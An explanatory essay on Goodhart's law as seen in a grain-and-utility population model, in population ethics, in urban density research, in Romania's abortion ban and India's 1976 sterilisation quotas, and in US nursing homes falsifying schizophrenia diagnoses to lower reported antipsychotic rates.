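A small model can show what would happen to welfare if somebody pushed population density as high as it would go. The historical data can't show this, and income is not the same as welfare. Suppose a community has 1,000 units of grain a year, which N people share equally, so each consumes c = 1,000/N. Each person's welfare, or utility, is ln(c), the natural logarithm of consumption, so an extra sack of grain matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A person who consumes 1 unit has a utility of zero, which represents a life neither better nor worse than no life. People need at least 0.8 units a year to survive, so the community can hold at most 1,250 people.

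Total utility is N × ln(1,000/N).

| People | Consumption each | Average utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.00 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 368 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 700 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1,250 | 0.80 | −0.22 | −279 |

Total utility rises with headcount up to 368 people, although average utility falls throughout. Beyond 368, total utility falls as headcount grows. It is back to zero at 1,000 people, and by 1,250 it is negative, so by the members' own utility it would be better if none of them had existed.

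Total utility stops rising at about 368 people because each newcomer reduces everyone else's consumption. When one more person joins N people, each of them loses about 1/N of a unit of utility, so together they lose about 1. The newcomer adds to the total only if her own utility is greater than 1, which requires consumption above e, or about 2.72. A total of 1,000 units provides that much for about 368 people (1,000/e).

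A planner who maximises density ignores this and stops at 1,250, where one more arrival would starve everyone. Survival sets that limit, and people can survive in conditions that make their lives worse than nothing. If the planner had checked the policy beforehand against records from communities of fewer than 368 people, they would have found more total utility in the larger communities every time. The records would not have shown that total utility falls in communities above that size, which makes this a case of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

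### If more people are part of the goal

The planner might reply that this treats people only as evidence of something else. If a life is good, the planner could argue, it is good that somebody gets to live it, and a world with more such lives is better. On that view, population is part of the true objective, and a planner who raises it is at least partly aiming at the right thing.

Total utilitarians agree. They hold that the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare, so the number of people counts as well as their average welfare. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that population should grow past the point where average happiness is greatest, which he thought Malthus's followers often took for the target, and stop where the number of people times their average happiness is greatest. In the grain model, that point is 368 people. Total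 utilitarians would therefore approve of growth from 100 to 368, even though it makes everyone already there poorer, but they would oppose any further growth and firmly condemn the result at 1,250.

This depends on the shape of the utility function. If utility were the square root of consumption, no life could have negative utility, and total utility would be √(1,000N), which rises with every extra person. It would reach about 1,118 at the survival limit, so a total utilitarian would also want maximum density. Whether the total utilitarian and the density maximiser disagree therefore depends on what poor lives are like. They may agree if a life at the edge of survival is still well worth living and crowding does little harm to others, but they will disagree if people can survive in misery.

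Average utilitarians rank populations by welfare per life. In the grain model, they would reject any growth, because each arrival lowers the average, and they would most prefer a population of one person with all 1,000 units and a utility of 6.9. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, reports a more serious objection from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a population of one person in constant torture. According to the average view, a population of millions whose torment was very slightly milder would be better.

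Parfit is better known for his objection to the total view. If only total welfare matters, then ten billion people with a very high quality of life would be a worse outcome than some far larger population with, in Parfit's words, "lives that are barely worth living" (quoted in Zuber et al., 2021, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*). Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It seems to support packing people in, since a large enough population can make up for almost any loss of quality of life.

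Parfit's conclusion supports maximising density less than it may appear to, because he was comparing populations with other things equal, and the larger one may need far more resources. In the grain model, 40,000 people with a utility of 0.01 each would have a total of 400, which is more than 1,000 units of grain can provide. But feeding them would take about 40,400 units. That much grain could instead support about 14,860 people with a utility of 1 each, for a total of about 14,860. With logarithmic utility, a total utilitarian ranks the huge, drab population above the small, happy one but would never choose to create it, since the same grain would always produce more total utility if shared among fewer people.

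Philosophers have not agreed on how to respond to the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that it has been surprisingly hard to find a theory that avoids the conclusion without implying something equally hard to believe. Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* that we should accept it, because several independent arguments support it and the only thing against it is an intuition that may be distorted. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, rejects the idea that a political philosophy should weigh the interests of an infinite set of possible people who will never exist, and objects that Parfit's cases could not arise in any actual society. If only existing people count, population size is no longer part of the objective and is only a proxy for welfare again. A government deciding how many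 births to encourage has to take some position on this, even if only implicitly.

### Density in modern cities

The link between productive land and crowded land has weakened since Malthus's time. As countries grew rich, their people began to have fewer children, and Acemoglu and colleagues report that denser countries are no longer generally richer. Density still affects city residents by bringing them closer to employers and shops, but also to exhaust fumes.

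*The economic effects of density* (Ahlfeldt and Pietrostefani, 2019) draws on 347 estimates from 180 studies to give one figure for each of 15 outcomes. For a large city in a rich country, 10 per cent more density is associated with wages about 0.4 per cent higher and rents about 1.5 per cent higher. Roughly half of the wage effect disappears once researchers account for the kind of worker who moves to dense places. Residents of denser cities drive less and have a wider choice of local services, but traffic is slower and the air is dirtier.

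The health evidence is poor. Ahlfeldt and Pietrostefani recommend a figure from a single 1999 study, in which mortality risk is about 0.9 per cent higher where density is 10 per cent higher. But in their own analysis of regions in developed countries, denser regions had slightly lower mortality and slightly longer life expectancy. These regions include countryside as well as towns, so the two results are not quite comparable, but even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

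People in denser places also report being slightly less satisfied with their lives. One earlier study estimates that satisfaction is about 0.04 per cent lower where density is 10 per cent higher, and Ahlfeldt and Pietrostefani's regional data show a similar pattern. This is a correlation, and unhappier people may be more likely to live in cities in the first place.

The rents people pay suggest that they like density. Ahlfeldt and Pietrostefani estimate the present value of a 1 per cent increase in density over all future years, using a discount rate of 5 per cent. Each resident gains $190 in wages after tax and faces $347 in extra rent. If people can move freely, they must be getting something else worth about $156, or they would leave. This calculation puts a dollar figure on Tiebout's inference, but the inference fails for people tied to a place by family or habit, who may pay the higher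 rent and get little in return.

The gains and losses also fall on different people. The average homeowner gains $291 because she enjoys the benefits without paying more rent, while the average renter loses $56. Most of the renter's loss comes from the uncertain satisfaction figure, and without it she loses $4. Either way, a city could become denser and more valuable on average while a large share of its residents gained nothing.

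These figures hold only for small changes, and Ahlfeldt and Pietrostefani warn against using them to judge large ones, such as a doubling of density. They also found that rents respond more strongly to density as cities get denser, while wages do not, which suggests that the costs of crowding eventually overtake the gains, much as they do in the grain model. The evidence is thin, with only 13 rent estimates, though a separate study of French cities found the same pattern. In poorer countries, wages seem to respond about twice as strongly, but there are too few studies to say whether density is good for residents overall.

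Rent becomes a less reliable sign of what people want when a government raises density. High rents in a city that grew dense by itself suggest that people are competing to live there. If the government gets the same density by restricting the land available for building, rents rise because space is scarce, even if nobody likes the city any better than before.

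## State targets for births and sterilisations in Romania and India

A government can raise or lower its population by changing the number of births rather than migration. In 1966 Romania's communist government set out to raise births. Ten years later India's government, ruling under emergency powers, set out to reduce them. Both governments wanted prosperity, but what they counted was births in Romania and sterilisations in India. Within about a year Romania's birth rate had doubled and India's sterilisations had more than tripled.

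### Romania's abortion ban

Romania legalised abortion in 1957 and provided it through the state health service. Transforming Anxieties of Ageing, a history project, reports that births then fell sharply, to 1.9 per woman by 1965. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. Modern contraceptives were scarce, so couples relied on abortion, and by the mid-1960s there were roughly four abortions for every live birth.

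Nicolae Ceaușescu, who became party leader in 1965, had reasons to worry about the low birth rate. A population that doesn't replace itself grows older, which leaves fewer workers to support each pensioner, and Romania's planned economy needed people for its new factories. He thought the country needed at least six million more children. The government also argued that abortion was bad for women's health, which was not absurd in a country where many women had had several. But its main argument was economic, and it treated births as a stand-in for future prosperity, whether or not a larger population is good in itself.

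*Decree 770*, a page by the European remembrance network ENRS, dates the decree to 1 October 1966 and describes it as the main part of a programme to speed up population growth. The decree banned abortion with exemptions, though people often call it a total ban. A woman could have a legal abortion if she was over 45, already had four children, had become pregnant through rape or incest, or faced a pregnancy that endangered her life. Serious hereditary illness and some disabilities also qualified. A medical commission had to approve each case, and anyone who bypassed it risked prison. The state also made modern contraceptives very hard to get and put an extra tax on childless adults over 25.

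Ceaușescu could have tried to make people want more children. Bigger flats, more nurseries and shorter working days would all have helped, but the state would have had to pay for them every year. It did offer some family benefits, but the decree was far cheaper and worked even on people whose wishes hadn't changed. Women could not legally end most pregnancies, could rarely prevent them reliably and could not freely leave the country, so a rising birth rate was no longer evidence that couples wanted children or could afford them.

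### What happened to births and to mothers

Births rose from about 274,000 in 1966 to about 528,000 in 1967, and the fertility rate went from 1.9 children per woman to 3.7. The rate then fell to about 2.9 by 1970 and close to 2.1 by 1983, as women found illegal abortionists or other ways round the law. The government responded by sending doctors into factories to examine women for pregnancy, posting security officers in hospitals and, in 1985, raising from four to five the number of children a woman needed for an exemption. Fertility rose slightly, to 2.2 in 1989.

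Dumanescu and Bolovan (2022) conclude that by the end of communism the level and pattern of fertility were very close to what they had been before the decree, and that the policy had caused only harm. They are right about the harm but may underestimate the ban's effect on fertility, which might have fallen well below 1.9 without it. After the new government repealed the ban in December 1989, the rate dropped to about 1.8 in 1990 and 1.3 by the middle of the decade. The economy was collapsing at the same time, so repeal can't explain the whole fall, but the ban was probably still forcing some births in its last year.

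Maternal deaths in Romania doubled under the abortion ban, from about 85 per 100,000 births in 1966 to about 170 in 1989, the highest rate in Europe, while childbirth became much safer elsewhere on the continent. Unsafe abortions caused most of these deaths and, by the usual estimate, killed nearly 10,000 women over the 23 years. The maternal death rate halved in 1990, after abortion became legal again. Romania's hospitals could not have improved that much in a year, so it is hard to attribute the fall to anything but the end of the ban.

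Many families also gave up children they could not look after. When the regime fell, at least 100,000 children were living in state institutions, and most of them had a living parent. ENRS describes one institution, Cighid, as a "camp" for disabled and ill children. The ban and the austerity of the 1980s both contributed to these abandonments. Ceaușescu cut food and heating to pay off foreign debt, so a couple who might have coped with an unplanned child in 1970 could find it impossible in 1985.

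The birth figures were accurate but showed none of this. The evidence was in death certificates and orphanages, and the government let few people publish it.

### The children born after the ban

*The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (Pop-Eleches, 2006) found that children born after the ban got more schooling and did better in the labour market than those born before it. An official could have pointed to these outcomes to defend the policy.

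The mothers' backgrounds explain this result. Educated women in towns had been the most likely to have abortions, so their share of births rose when abortion became illegal. Their children tend to stay at school longer, with or without a ban. When Pop-Eleches controlled for the mothers' backgrounds, the result reversed, and children born after the ban did worse than similar children born before it.

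A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 100 babies are born before the ban. Of these, 20 have educated mothers and will get 12 years of schooling, while the other 80 will get 8, so the average is 8.8 years. After the ban, 200 babies are born. Of these, 80 have educated mothers and will get 11.5 years, while the other 120 will get 7.5. Children in both groups get half a year less schooling than before, yet the average rises to 9.1 years.

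These children may have suffered because their parents did not want them or could not afford them, or because their classes were far larger than those of children a year older. Pop-Eleches found that crowding in schools accounts for part of the effect. A government that planned ahead could have reduced this crowding by building more classrooms.

Births rose most sharply among educated women at first, but over the whole period less-educated women had more of the extra children, probably because they had less access to contraceptives or a discreet doctor. The policy may eventually have undermined its own aim of raising births, since Romanian census data up to 2011 indicate that people whose mothers had been subject to the ban wanted fewer children. The lower social standing they inherited explains only about a third of the difference.

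### Why India wanted fewer births

India tried to slow its population growth for a quarter of a century before it used force. Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, trace the policy to 1951, when India announced the world's first state programme to limit population. By the end of that decade, economists and officials broadly agreed that high fertility was holding poor countries back, and a study commissioned by the World Bank supported this view for India. India's output was growing by roughly 3.5 per cent a year and its population by roughly 2.2 per cent, so output per head was growing by only about 1.3 per cent.

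*Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, which draws on the archive of the later official inquiry, argues that the government meant family planning as a technical solution to poverty. People who remember the sterilisations now forget that aim. It should be taken seriously, because without it the episode looks like plain cruelty, when many of the officials involved thought they were helping the poor.

Gentler methods had disappointed Indian officials. Few people came to the clinics of the 1950s. The intrauterine device, introduced in 1965, quickly became popular, but the public turned against it because of its side effects. From the mid-1960s the central government gave each state a yearly target and paid people who accepted sterilisation. Even then, the number of sterilisations was a poor measure of what people wanted. Pelras and Renk cite earlier research showing that sterilisations rose when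 the payments were large or the harvest was bad, which suggests that many of the men who agreed needed the money.

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency, which lasted 21 months. The government censored the press and, according to India's Press Information Bureau, held nearly 35,000 people without trial under a single preventive-detention law. Gandhi's son Sanjay, who had no government post, took up family planning as one of his causes and toured the states to press for results. In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a new population policy. An article in The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine, reports that he ruled out compulsory sterilisation nationwide, partly because India's hospitals and administrators couldn't cope. But the central government would let individual states make sterilisation compulsory.

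### How the quotas worked

India's central government first decided how far the birth rate should fall. It then divided the necessary sterilisations among the states, using a formula based on factors such as population, female literacy and economic development. Each state divided its share among districts and public employees. Health workers and teachers often had quotas, and in some states police officers and tax collectors did too.

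Sur (2021), in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, describes how Indian states punished health staff who missed sterilisation targets. In Bihar, staff could expect a reprimand for missing the target, the loss of pay rises for reaching less than three-quarters of it, and dismissal for reaching less than half. Uttar Pradesh withheld the June 1976 wages of more than 24,000 health employees, and paid family-planning staff 6 rupees for each person they brought in above their quota. In some places, officials also required people to show a sterilisation certificate to get subsidised food, irrigation water or treatment at a public hospital.

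A certificate requirement like this formally allows a labourer to refuse the operation, but he then goes without his ration card. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) quotes a man who agreed because he had to save his job and bring up his family. There was also outright violence, including police use of weapons and tear gas.

*Data on Sterilization* (2025), a reply by India's Ministry of Home Affairs to a parliamentary question, reproduces the inquiry's yearly figures. The last column below shows the number of sterilisations performed in 1976–77 divided by the central government's target.

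| | Performed 1975–76 | Target 1976–77 | Performed 1976–77 | Performed ÷ target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 2.1 |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 1.1 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 |
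| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 1.9 |

Other counts give 8.3 million for the year, perhaps because some of the inquiry's state figures stop early. About three-quarters of the operations were vasectomies, which are quicker and safer than female sterilisations. In September 1976, doctors carried out more than 1.7 million sterilisations, as many as in an average year of the previous decade.

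The total came to almost twice the target, even though officials could have stopped once they reached it and Haryana's target was lower than the year before. Several states set themselves higher targets than the central government had given them, and Singh and Vincent describe states and districts competing with one another, with gold medals for officials who performed well. A chief minister who wanted to impress Sanjay Gandhi had no reason to stop at 100 per cent of the target. The states near Delhi, where Sanjay Gandhi had most influence, exceeded their targets by the most.

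### What the count left out

The government hoped that fewer births would bring prosperity, and it counted sterilisations to judge whether births would fall. Health workers got credit for each operation whether or not it would prevent a birth. Sterilising a sixty-year-old man whose wife was past childbearing counted as much as sterilising a thirty-year-old father of two, and the older man might be easier to find.

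Officials sterilised people whom the rules excluded. In Uttar Pradesh these included 11,434 people with fewer than two children and 69 who were over 55. Pelras and Renk write that the inquiry received 110,701 reports of ineligible people being sterilised across India and 9,566 complaints about the use of force.

Singh and Vincent used household surveys and found no evidence that the drive reduced fertility. If they are right, it failed even by the government's own standard. Some of the men may already have had all the children they wanted. Officials may also have reported some operations that never took place, to save their jobs, though Singh and Vincent think this was rare. Their method compares places with more and less coercion, so it could miss a modest fall that happened everywhere. But about 8 per cent of couples of childbearing age had a partner sterilised, and if many of them had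 been planning more children, the surveys would probably show a fall in fertility.

The inquiry that collected the complaints was the Shah Commission, which the next government set up in May 1977 under a retired chief justice. It heard of 548 sterilisations of unmarried people. Accounts of its figure for deaths differ slightly. The ministry's reply gives 1,774, Sur gives 1,778, and Pelras and Renk give 1,690. All of these are deaths that somebody reported. Camp staff generally provided no aftercare, so a man who died of an infection at home a fortnight later might never have entered the record, and the true number could be a good deal higher. (Some of the deaths may also have had nothing to do with the operation.)

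Sur reports that in a survey in four northern states, only about 19 per cent of the sterilised people interviewed had gone on their own initiative. Most named government officials or health workers as the influence, and none said that money had persuaded them. Health workers told people that the operation was simple and safe, and quietly assured those with doubts that a doctor could reverse it, although in practice nobody was performing reversals.

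The government had censored newspapers and jailed critics, which made it hard to learn any of this. In January 1977, Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, and the sterilisations became the main issue. Her party lost in March, most heavily where the drive had been harshest. Indians were thus able to vote on the policy within a year, whereas Romanians waited 23 years for their government to fall. After Gandhi returned to office in 1980, she tried to recall copies of the inquiry's report, according to the Internet Archive's entry for the Shah Commission, but some readers kept theirs.

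### Distrust of clinics

The health service that carried out the sterilisations also vaccinated children and delivered babies. Pelras and Renk used a 1982 survey of rural households to see whether parents avoided the service afterwards. They compared children born after April 1976 with their older siblings, and checked whether the difference was larger in states that had exceeded their targets by more. Comparing siblings removes the effect of anything about a mother that stays the same over time, such as how far she lives from a clinic.

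Children born after the sterilisation drive began were about 17 per cent less likely to have had any vaccine in a state that performed twice its target number of sterilisations than in one that only met its target. They were about 34 per cent less likely to have had the triple vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

The smaller figure, for any vaccine, is more reliable because it is unlikely to be due to chance. The triple-vaccine result among siblings could easily be, since there are only 16 states to compare. But younger children have had less time to get vaccinated, which would distort the any-vaccine comparison if children in the harshest states tended to get their first vaccine at a different age. Pelras and Renk could not check this. They think lost trust was the cause, and the effect did seem stronger among better-educated parents, who were more likely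 to have followed the news.

Sur estimates that, forty years after the drive, an average increase in sterilisations above the previous year's level still lowers the share of households that use public health care by 18.6 percentage points. The overall share is about 44 per cent. People in the states with the most sterilisations also have less confidence in government doctors and more in private ones, most of whom have no medical qualification.

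To separate the effect of the drive from other differences between these states, Sur used their distance from Delhi. Sanjay Gandhi's influence faded with distance, and Sur assumed that distance did not otherwise affect where people go when they are ill. That assumption is doubtful because states near Delhi differ from southern states in schooling, politics and how well their clinics work. Sur checked that distance was unrelated to several characteristics of the states before the drive, which gives the assumption some support, but an effect this large after four decades still calls for some caution.

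Evidence from Peru makes the general idea more believable. More than 260,000 women there were sterilised in a family-planning campaign, many of them allegedly without consent. Leon-Ciliotta, Zejcirovic and Fernandez (2025), in *Policymaking, Trust, and the Demand for Public Services*, found that news of the allegations reduced people's use of contraception, antenatal care and maternity services.

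The damage in India may go beyond health care. Singh and Vincent compared crime records for 199 districts and found that murders rose by about 17 per cent and reported rapes by about 33 per cent in the districts with the most coercion, relative to the rest. Murder figures are fairly reliable, but some of the rise in rapes could come from more women going to the police. It is much less clear why a sterilisation drive would lead to murder. Singh and Vincent suggest that men felt humiliated and saw their masculinity as threatened, and that they passed this on to their sons. Men in those districts did report lower life satisfaction, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The study also found that fewer women in these districts later chose sterilisation, so the drive may have put people off the procedure the government was counting.

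### Lowering births without force

Romania had already shown that birth rates can change a great deal without coercion. Births fell after it legalised abortion in 1957 because women could choose to end a pregnancy. The government hadn't intended to reduce the population and disliked the result. But the fertility rate of 1.9 reflected how many children couples wanted given their housing and jobs, and the government could have responded by improving housing.

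India gave up forced sterilisation in 1977, and fertility fell from around five children per woman to about two. The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025) describes this as a shift to voluntary participation. That is broadly fair, though the state kept its targets until 1996 and shifted its focus from men to women. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* cites a 2015–16 survey that put female sterilisation at 36 per cent and male sterilisation at 0.3 per cent. Sterilisation targets returned briefly in February 2020, when officials in Madhya Pradesh ordered that male health workers who failed to bring in a single man for vasectomy should lose their pay. Firstpost's *Madhya Pradesh govt scraps circular that set sterilisation targets* reports that the state's health minister withdrew the order after an outcry.

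Kerala missed its sterilisation target in 1976–77, but by 1991 its fertility rate was about 1.8, far below that of Uttar Pradesh, which had doubled its target. Kerala also had unusually high female literacy and low infant mortality. The two states differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why Kerala's fertility fell.

A programme in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, comes closer to a fair test. From 1977, health workers visited married women at home in about half of 141 villages and offered them a choice of contraceptives, and later vaccines and care in pregnancy. The other villages had only the ordinary government service. The villages were not chosen at random, but fertility in the two groups had been similar beforehand. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 per cent lower in the programme villages, and that the gap lasted until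 1996. Fewer children died in those villages, and the women were healthier. Women could turn the health workers away, so the number who accepted contraceptives was also some evidence that they wanted them.

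## Quiet behaviour as a measure of care in nursing homes

Unlike the women of Matlab, who could turn a health worker away, a nursing-home resident with dementia usually can't leave, and she may be unable to refuse a tablet or explain what is wrong. Relatives and inspectors who visit for an hour therefore judge her care partly by how she behaves. People with dementia often shout, hit out at carers or keep getting out of bed because they are in pain, are frightened or need the toilet. Where staff deal with these problems promptly, residents tend to be calmer, so a quiet lounge is some evidence of good care.

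Antipsychotic drugs can make a lounge quiet too. Doctors use them mainly to treat delusions and hallucinations in illnesses such as schizophrenia, but many also make people drowsy. A drowsy resident stops calling out even if no one has found out why she was calling.

### Chemical restraint

Chemical restraint means giving a resident a sedating drug for the convenience of staff and not to treat a medical symptom. US rules forbid this in homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older and poorer people. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reviewed government inspections of 40 homes, and its report, *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), describes how homes do this anyway.

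In one Virginia home, a woman with dementia shouted at night when staff were slow to answer her call light, and the home gave her an antipsychotic for the shouting. The same home drugged a man who kept trying to get back into bed after staff put him in his wheelchair. Elsewhere, a resident who hated the shower nozzle was much calmer when carers poured water over her from a cup. Her care plan didn't mention the cup, and she stayed on antipsychotics.

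A director of nursing told inspectors that medication always came first because it was "fastest and easiest." Finding out that a resident dislikes the shower takes more of a carer's time, and many homes are short of carers.

Quiet can also hide illness. One man with dementia grew slightly more agitated, and his doctor raised the dose of his medication, but he turned out to have pneumonia. He came back from hospital much better, even singing, but nobody reviewed the higher dose.

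HHS OIG chose these inspections partly because they had found problems, and they date from 2018 to 2021, so they don't show how common such cases are now.

### The trials behind the boxed warning

Antipsychotics help some people with dementia, but the average benefit is small. In 2006 the psychiatrist Lon Schneider and colleagues reported a trial of 421 American outpatients with Alzheimer's disease, who took one of three antipsychotics or a placebo. After 12 weeks, between 26 and 32 per cent of those on each drug had improved, compared with 21 per cent of those on the placebo. That difference could easily have been due to chance, and more patients stopped treatment because of side effects on the drugs than on the placebo.

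The US Food and Drug Administration pooled 17 placebo-controlled trials of the newer antipsychotics in elderly people with dementia. Over a typical ten-week trial, about 4.5 per cent of those on a drug died, compared with about 2.6 per cent of those on a placebo. That is about one extra death for every 53 people treated. Most of the deaths came from heart problems or infections such as pneumonia. These are common causes of death at that age, so a doctor with a few dozen frail patients would be unlikely to notice the extra deaths.

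In 2005 the FDA made manufacturers of newer antipsychotics print a boxed warning, its most serious kind, about the increased risk of death. It extended the warning to older ones in 2008. A British trial, reported by Clive Ballard and colleagues in 2009, suggests that the danger continues with longer use. They randomly assigned care-home residents with Alzheimer's disease who were already on antipsychotics to continue or switch to a placebo. After a year, 70 per cent of those assigned to continue were alive, compared with 77 per cent of those assigned to the placebo. After two years the figures were 46 and 71 per cent. The trial had only 165 participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the FDA's figures also show a higher risk of death with the drugs.

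The American Psychiatric Association concluded that the drugs have little benefit in dementia. According to HHS OIG's summary of the association's guidelines, doctors should try other approaches first and use the drugs only for symptoms that are severe, dangerous or very distressing to the patient. Even then, they should use the lowest dose for a short time.

### A published rate for every home

Residents may be quiet because they are sedated, so a regulator can track the use of sedating drugs. In 2011 HHS OIG reported that 88 per cent of Medicare claims for the newer antipsychotics in nursing homes were for residents with the condition named in the drugs' boxed warning. The following year the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees nearly 16,000 homes, began tracking and publishing the percentage of each home's long-stay residents (those staying 101 days or more) who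 received an antipsychotic.

CMS excluded residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome from the measure because antipsychotics can be a proper treatment for all three. Without this exclusion, a home could have improved its antipsychotic rate by turning away people with schizophrenia or taking them off drugs they needed.

CMS (2013) also announced a target of cutting the national rate by 15 per cent by the end of that year, and CMS (2017) reported that it had met a later goal of 30 per cent by the end of 2016. In 2015 the rate became part of the Five-Star Quality Rating System, which families use to compare homes. Homes also have money at stake in the rating. *Providers Beware of CMS Changes for Measuring Antipsychotics* (Connole, 2026) quotes a consultant who says that many homes have arrangements with hospitals that send them patients, and that most need at least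 three stars to qualify.

The official national rate of antipsychotic use among long-stay nursing home residents has fallen by about 41 per cent. CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* gives a rate of 23.9 per cent at the end of 2011 and 14.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025.

Nursing homes supplied the data themselves. Staff regularly assess each resident for a national database, the Minimum Data Set, recording the resident's diagnoses and the number of days in the previous seven on which they received an antipsychotic. Homes could therefore lower their reported rate of antipsychotic use by giving fewer drugs or by changing the recorded diagnoses.

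### How a diagnosis lowers the rate

Imagine a home with 100 long-stay residents, 30 of whom take antipsychotics. Five of the 30 really have schizophrenia, so the measure excludes them, and the home reports 25 residents out of 95. The table compares two ways to lower this rate.

| | Residents on antipsychotics | Residents left out | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 5 | 25/95 = 26.3% |
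| Staff stop the drugs for 20 residents | 10 | 5 | 5/95 = 5.3% |
| Staff record 20 more residents as having schizophrenia | 30 | 25 | 5/75 = 6.7% |

Relabelling 20 residents improves the rate almost as much as taking 20 off the drugs, but it needs no extra carers and the lounge stays quiet.

Some homes did this. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia to Mask the Misuse* (2026), based on the same 40 inspections, quotes a director of nursing at one of the homes who told inspectors, "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures." In one home, the reported rate fell from over 80 per cent to 5 per cent within a few years as staff systematically added schizophrenia to residents' records. If that home had 100 residents and prescribed as before, it would have had to relabel about 79 of them.

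The methods were often routine. Some homes set their electronic records to flag anyone who took an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis. At one, a nurse practitioner added the diagnosis for dozens of residents in a single day. Other homes changed assessments they had already submitted and claimed to CMS that they were fixing data-entry errors. Company officials instructed staff at two homes to use a "schizophrenia umbrella" of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy, alcoholism and coma. Some employees objected, but managers overruled them.

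This is adversarial Goodhart, but the homes had reasons besides their star ratings to record false diagnoses. A pharmacist must review each resident's drugs every month and query any antipsychotic that lacks a suitable diagnosis, and inspectors look for the same thing. A false diagnosis satisfied both safeguards as well as distorting the published rate.

The false schizophrenia diagnoses harmed residents directly. Staff sometimes attributed symptoms of an infection to schizophrenia before anyone had properly examined the patient. People with dementia missed out on suitable care because their records listed a different condition. Homes also failed to tell relatives, who were often best placed to object. One family member had gone with a resident to all of his appointments at the veterans' health service and never heard about his new psychiatric diagnosis.

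### Checking homes against insurance claims

Falsified records are easier to catch when someone else keeps a record of the same thing. When a Medicare patient sees a doctor or has a test, the provider submits a claim that includes a diagnosis, and pharmacies submit claims for the drugs they dispense. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs* (2021) compared these claims with the homes' own assessments for 2018.

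Homes had reported 98,227 residents aged 65 or over as having schizophrenia. For 29,617 of them, or 30 per cent, HHS OIG found no visit, test or treatment for schizophrenia in two years of claims. Of these, 71 per cent had a prescription for an antipsychotic. HHS OIG also found 12,091 long-stay residents whose homes had not reported an antipsychotic in a quarter when a pharmacy had dispensed one to them. Not all of these omissions were concealment, because a resident could take the drug for a month but not during the seven days that the assessment covers.

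A missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, because some of these residents may have had schizophrenia and received no care for it, as HHS OIG acknowledged. But schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood and rarely begins in old age, so a sudden increase among nursing-home residents needs an explanation other than new illness.

HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) found that the number of residents with a reported but unsupported schizophrenia diagnosis rose from 6,465 in 2015, the year the rate of antipsychotic use began to affect star ratings, to 19,009 in 2019. The 2019 figure is lower than the 29,617 another report gives for 2018, probably because the two reports selected residents differently. In 99 homes, at least a fifth of residents had an unsupported diagnosis, and 88 per cent of those homes were run for profit,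 compared with about 69 per cent of homes nationally. One five-star home reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, but only three had a claim to support the diagnosis.

### The move to other drugs

Without falsifying records, a home can also lower its published antipsychotic rate by switching residents to other drugs that affect the brain but aren't counted in that rate. HHS OIG used pharmacy claims to study prescriptions for long-stay residents aged 65 and over. Between 2011 and 2019, the share prescribed an antipsychotic fell from 31 to 22 per cent, while the share prescribed an anticonvulsant rose from 28 to 40 per cent. Anticonvulsants treat epilepsy but can also calm people, and several have their own boxed warnings for dangers such as liver failure. The share of residents prescribed any psychotropic drug, meaning one that affects mental processes and behaviour, stayed at about 80 per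 cent.

The totals support HHS OIG's conclusion that use shifted from antipsychotics to anticonvulsants. It is less clear that doctors were giving anticonvulsants to the same people, or for the same reasons. Anticonvulsants also treat nerve pain, and HHS OIG did not examine medical records to find out why doctors prescribed them. The steady 80 per cent is little evidence of a switch, because it covers 19 categories of drug, including antidepressants. A resident who stopped taking an antipsychotic but stayed on an antidepressant would still count towards it.

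CMS had already told inspectors in its guidance that use of other psychotropic drugs should not increase as antipsychotic use fell, unless residents had a clinical need for them. After the 2022 report, it said that new inspection guidance would "specifically target inappropriate use of anticonvulsants," according to McKnight's, a trade publication. However, CMS's *Quality Measures* page still lists measures for antipsychotics, antianxiety drugs and hypnotics but not anticonvulsants.

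### Audits and a new measure

CMS noticed the false diagnoses in 2016, a year after it added the rate to the star ratings, but took much longer to deal with them. It began with special inspections and in 2022 piloted audits of residents' records. The auditors found that homes had attributed behaviour caused by dementia to schizophrenia. CMS made the audits routine in early 2023. Under the rules it announced that January, a home that fails drops to one star for its quality measures for six months, which also lowers its overall rating by one star. WHCA's *CMS Revises Two Memos Regarding Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* shows that audit findings were still changing homes' ratings in September 2025.

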